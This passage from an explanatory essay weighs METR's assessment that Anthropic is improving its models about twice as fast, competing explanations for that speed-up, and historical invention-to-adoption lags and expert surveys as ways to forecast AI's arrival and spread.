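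In-house use is not new. Standard Oil of Indiana ran the Burton cracking process in its own refineries, and Enos sensibly counted the first commercial operation as the innovation. Google used MapReduce before anyone outside the company could. But AI companies use their unreleased models to help build the next ones, and that may be new.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people have still come up with the ideas and run the projects. If AI takes over more of that work, the research stage could become much shorter than it has been historically.

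METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment.

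METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the change. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up.

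The assessment has several limits, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.
- It covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result carries over to other work. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.
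- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80%.
- AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting increase in that rate look more likely.

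Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company meets if it either observes or expects AI to have doubled the pace of progress. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

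A doubling of progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each supplied half of the old growth. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate and total growth doubles, the contribution from algorithms has to triple. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and computing matter equally:

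algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computers, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which rises to about ten after accounting for researchers using up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

If Cotra is right, the same arithmetic also shows a bottleneck, because a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled progress. Cotra still worries that the gains will compound as better models speed up the research that produces even better ones. A simple extrapolation of that compounding implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

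### Other explanations for the speed-up

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computers for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments are a separate use. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45

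With the same computers, tripling progress would take about 7.4 times the labour. If computing also triples, three times the labour is enough, and the extra computers supply 45% of the gain. On this basis, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. Separating AI's contribution from that of computing is important for a forecast, because a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds but has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity. One could still call AI the root cause, because it made the extra computers worth buying.

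In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling about a year later, which may just be a delayed benefit from the same method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits the first part of this account, as it found acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

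METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason for the fast pace now. Most of its evidence for AI's current role is secret. The next year or two should help to distinguish between the explanations, because a one-off gain from a new training method would leave the pace at about double, while a feedback loop would keep raising it.

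Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but sees only moderately more reason to think that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. The doubling rules out the view that more labour is useless without more computers, unless Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also bought many more computers. Either way, a shortage of computers could still slow progress later.

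Faster research could still leave a long lag if products take as long to spread as they did in the past. Suppose an essential idea is missing, and researchers at the old pace would have needed nine years to find it, until the end of 2035. At twice the pace, they find it by mid-2031. If a product then goes on sale at once and takes 18 years to reach widespread use, the median in Gross and colleagues' data, widespread use moves from 2053 to 2049. If the pace compounds instead, at two times the old rate in 2027, four in 2028 and eight in 2029, researchers find the idea in the spring of 2029, and widespread use comes in 2047.

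So even explosive progress in research saves only about six or seven of the 27 years, unless it also speeds up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think it mostly won't. People who expect superintelligence think that a capable enough system would remove the obstacles to its own use, for example by designing better trials or starting firms that compete with the slow ones. Historical lags can't settle this, because no earlier technology could have removed the obstacles to its own use.

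The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up the search for a missing idea as much as it speeds up ordinary improvements. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this. They see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, on which AI has improved quickly, and open-ended tasks. Finding an unknown idea is among the most open-ended kinds of research. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These were first results, though, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

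### What the lag tables imply for AI

If AI belongs with the products in Enos's list, and its invention dates from the transformer in 2017, it has been waiting nine years. Fourteen of the 35 products took longer than nine years to go on sale, and eight of those 14 went on sale within the next five. The method for inventions that have already been waiting would therefore give AI an 8/14, or 57%, chance of a first sale by the end of 2031.

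One could equally start in 2012, when deep networks became good at recognising objects in photos. That was 14 years ago. Six products on Enos's list took longer than that to go on sale, but none did so in the next five years, because the list has no lags between 14 and 22 years. Moving the start back by five years therefore cuts the chance of going on sale in the next five years from 57% to zero, which is absurd. The log-normal curve that roughly fits Enos's list avoids this problem because it is smooth, giving 39% with the later start and 36% with the earlier one.

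If AI still lacks an essential idea, the lag from invention to innovation has not started. At best, someone finds the idea now and the lag begins. Nine of Enos's 35 products went from invention to innovation in five years or less.

| Start of the clock | First sale by the end of 2031, from Enos's list | The same, from the smooth curve | Widespread use, from the median in Gross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
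| Photo recognition, 2012 | 0% (0 of 6) | 36% | 2044 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 57% (8 of 14) | 39% | 2049 |
| Missing idea, found in 2026 | 26% (9 of 35) | 26% | 2058 |
| Missing idea, found in 2035 | 0% | 0% | 2067 |

The last column adds 32 years, the median time from invention to widespread use. The nine or 14 years that have already passed don't change this median, because even the fastest of the 13 technologies took 20 years. Counting from 2017, widespread use would come in 2037 if AI matched the fastest technology and in 2086 if it matched the slowest.

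All these figures come from successes. If half of comparable inventions never reach the market, the 57% drops to 16%.

The 57% has a more basic problem. Language models are already on sale, so by Enos's definition the lag for the transformer ended years ago. The percentage can only refer to a product that nobody sells yet, such as an AI that can take over most office jobs completely. But Enos measured the lag from when someone conceived a product in roughly its commercial form, and the transformer of 2017 was a design for translating text, not an early version of a general office worker. So nobody can date the start of the lag for that product.

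Gross and colleagues' figures are easier to apply, because their second stage can start with ChatGPT's release in 2022. Their median of 18 years would put the end of that stage in 2040, and their range would put it between 2030 and 2068. That stage is also already over if we measure it by the share of American adults who use AI, though it may not be if we measure it by hours of work.

Someone who thinks AI is missing no essential idea will therefore regard the historical lag to first sale as irrelevant and argue only about adoption. Someone who thinks an idea is missing can still use Enos's list, but must also guess when that idea will arrive, and the list contains no information about that.

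### A capability, a product or an economic effect?

Many AI forecasters predict when a system will be able to do something, and leave out adoption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up the engineers now. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate. If AI made engineers twice as fast today and the remainder doubled every six months, AI would make them nine times as fast in 18 months. This is an inside view with no reference class. It could be far more accurate than an average lag for past inventions such as the zipper and the jet engine, or it could fail as soon as the trend changes.

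Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, applied a similar method to Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead most of the work by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates for a much broader capability, which was beating 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AI does this within this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) answered 2047.

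| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Perhaps the end of 2027 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, in the survey that the RAND report cites | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
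| Lee's rule, from 2017 | Commercial ubiquity | 2047 |
| Median in Gross and colleagues, from 2017 | Use reaches 20% of its peak | 2049 |

Five of the seven dates fall between 2047 and 2050, but this overlap between the surveys and the two historical rules is a coincidence. The surveys estimate when a capability that doesn't exist yet will arrive, while the historical rules estimate how long an existing technology will take to spread. If the experts are right about 2050 and adoption then takes another 18 years, AI of that kind will reach widespread use around 2068. If the capability arrives in 2030, much earlier than the experts expect, the same 18-year lag puts widespread use around 2048.

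The dates forecast by the institute's panel may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. But 18 months is a short period, and the comparison mostly covered forecasts of AI capabilities. Someone can underestimate those and still be right about how long firms take to change. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out.

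Revenue is closer to an economic end event, because customers pay only for what they think is useful. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In 2026 it had so far been growing at a rate of eight times a year. Such fast growth would be unlikely if firms were only experimenting with AI.

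However, part of the acceleration comes from the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue has been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and keep growing 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, though neither company's growth has sped up. The total can't keep growing faster than the fastest-growing company. Revenue also comes first from the customers who find AI easiest to use, such as programmers, so it doesn't show how long hospitals or factories will take to follow.
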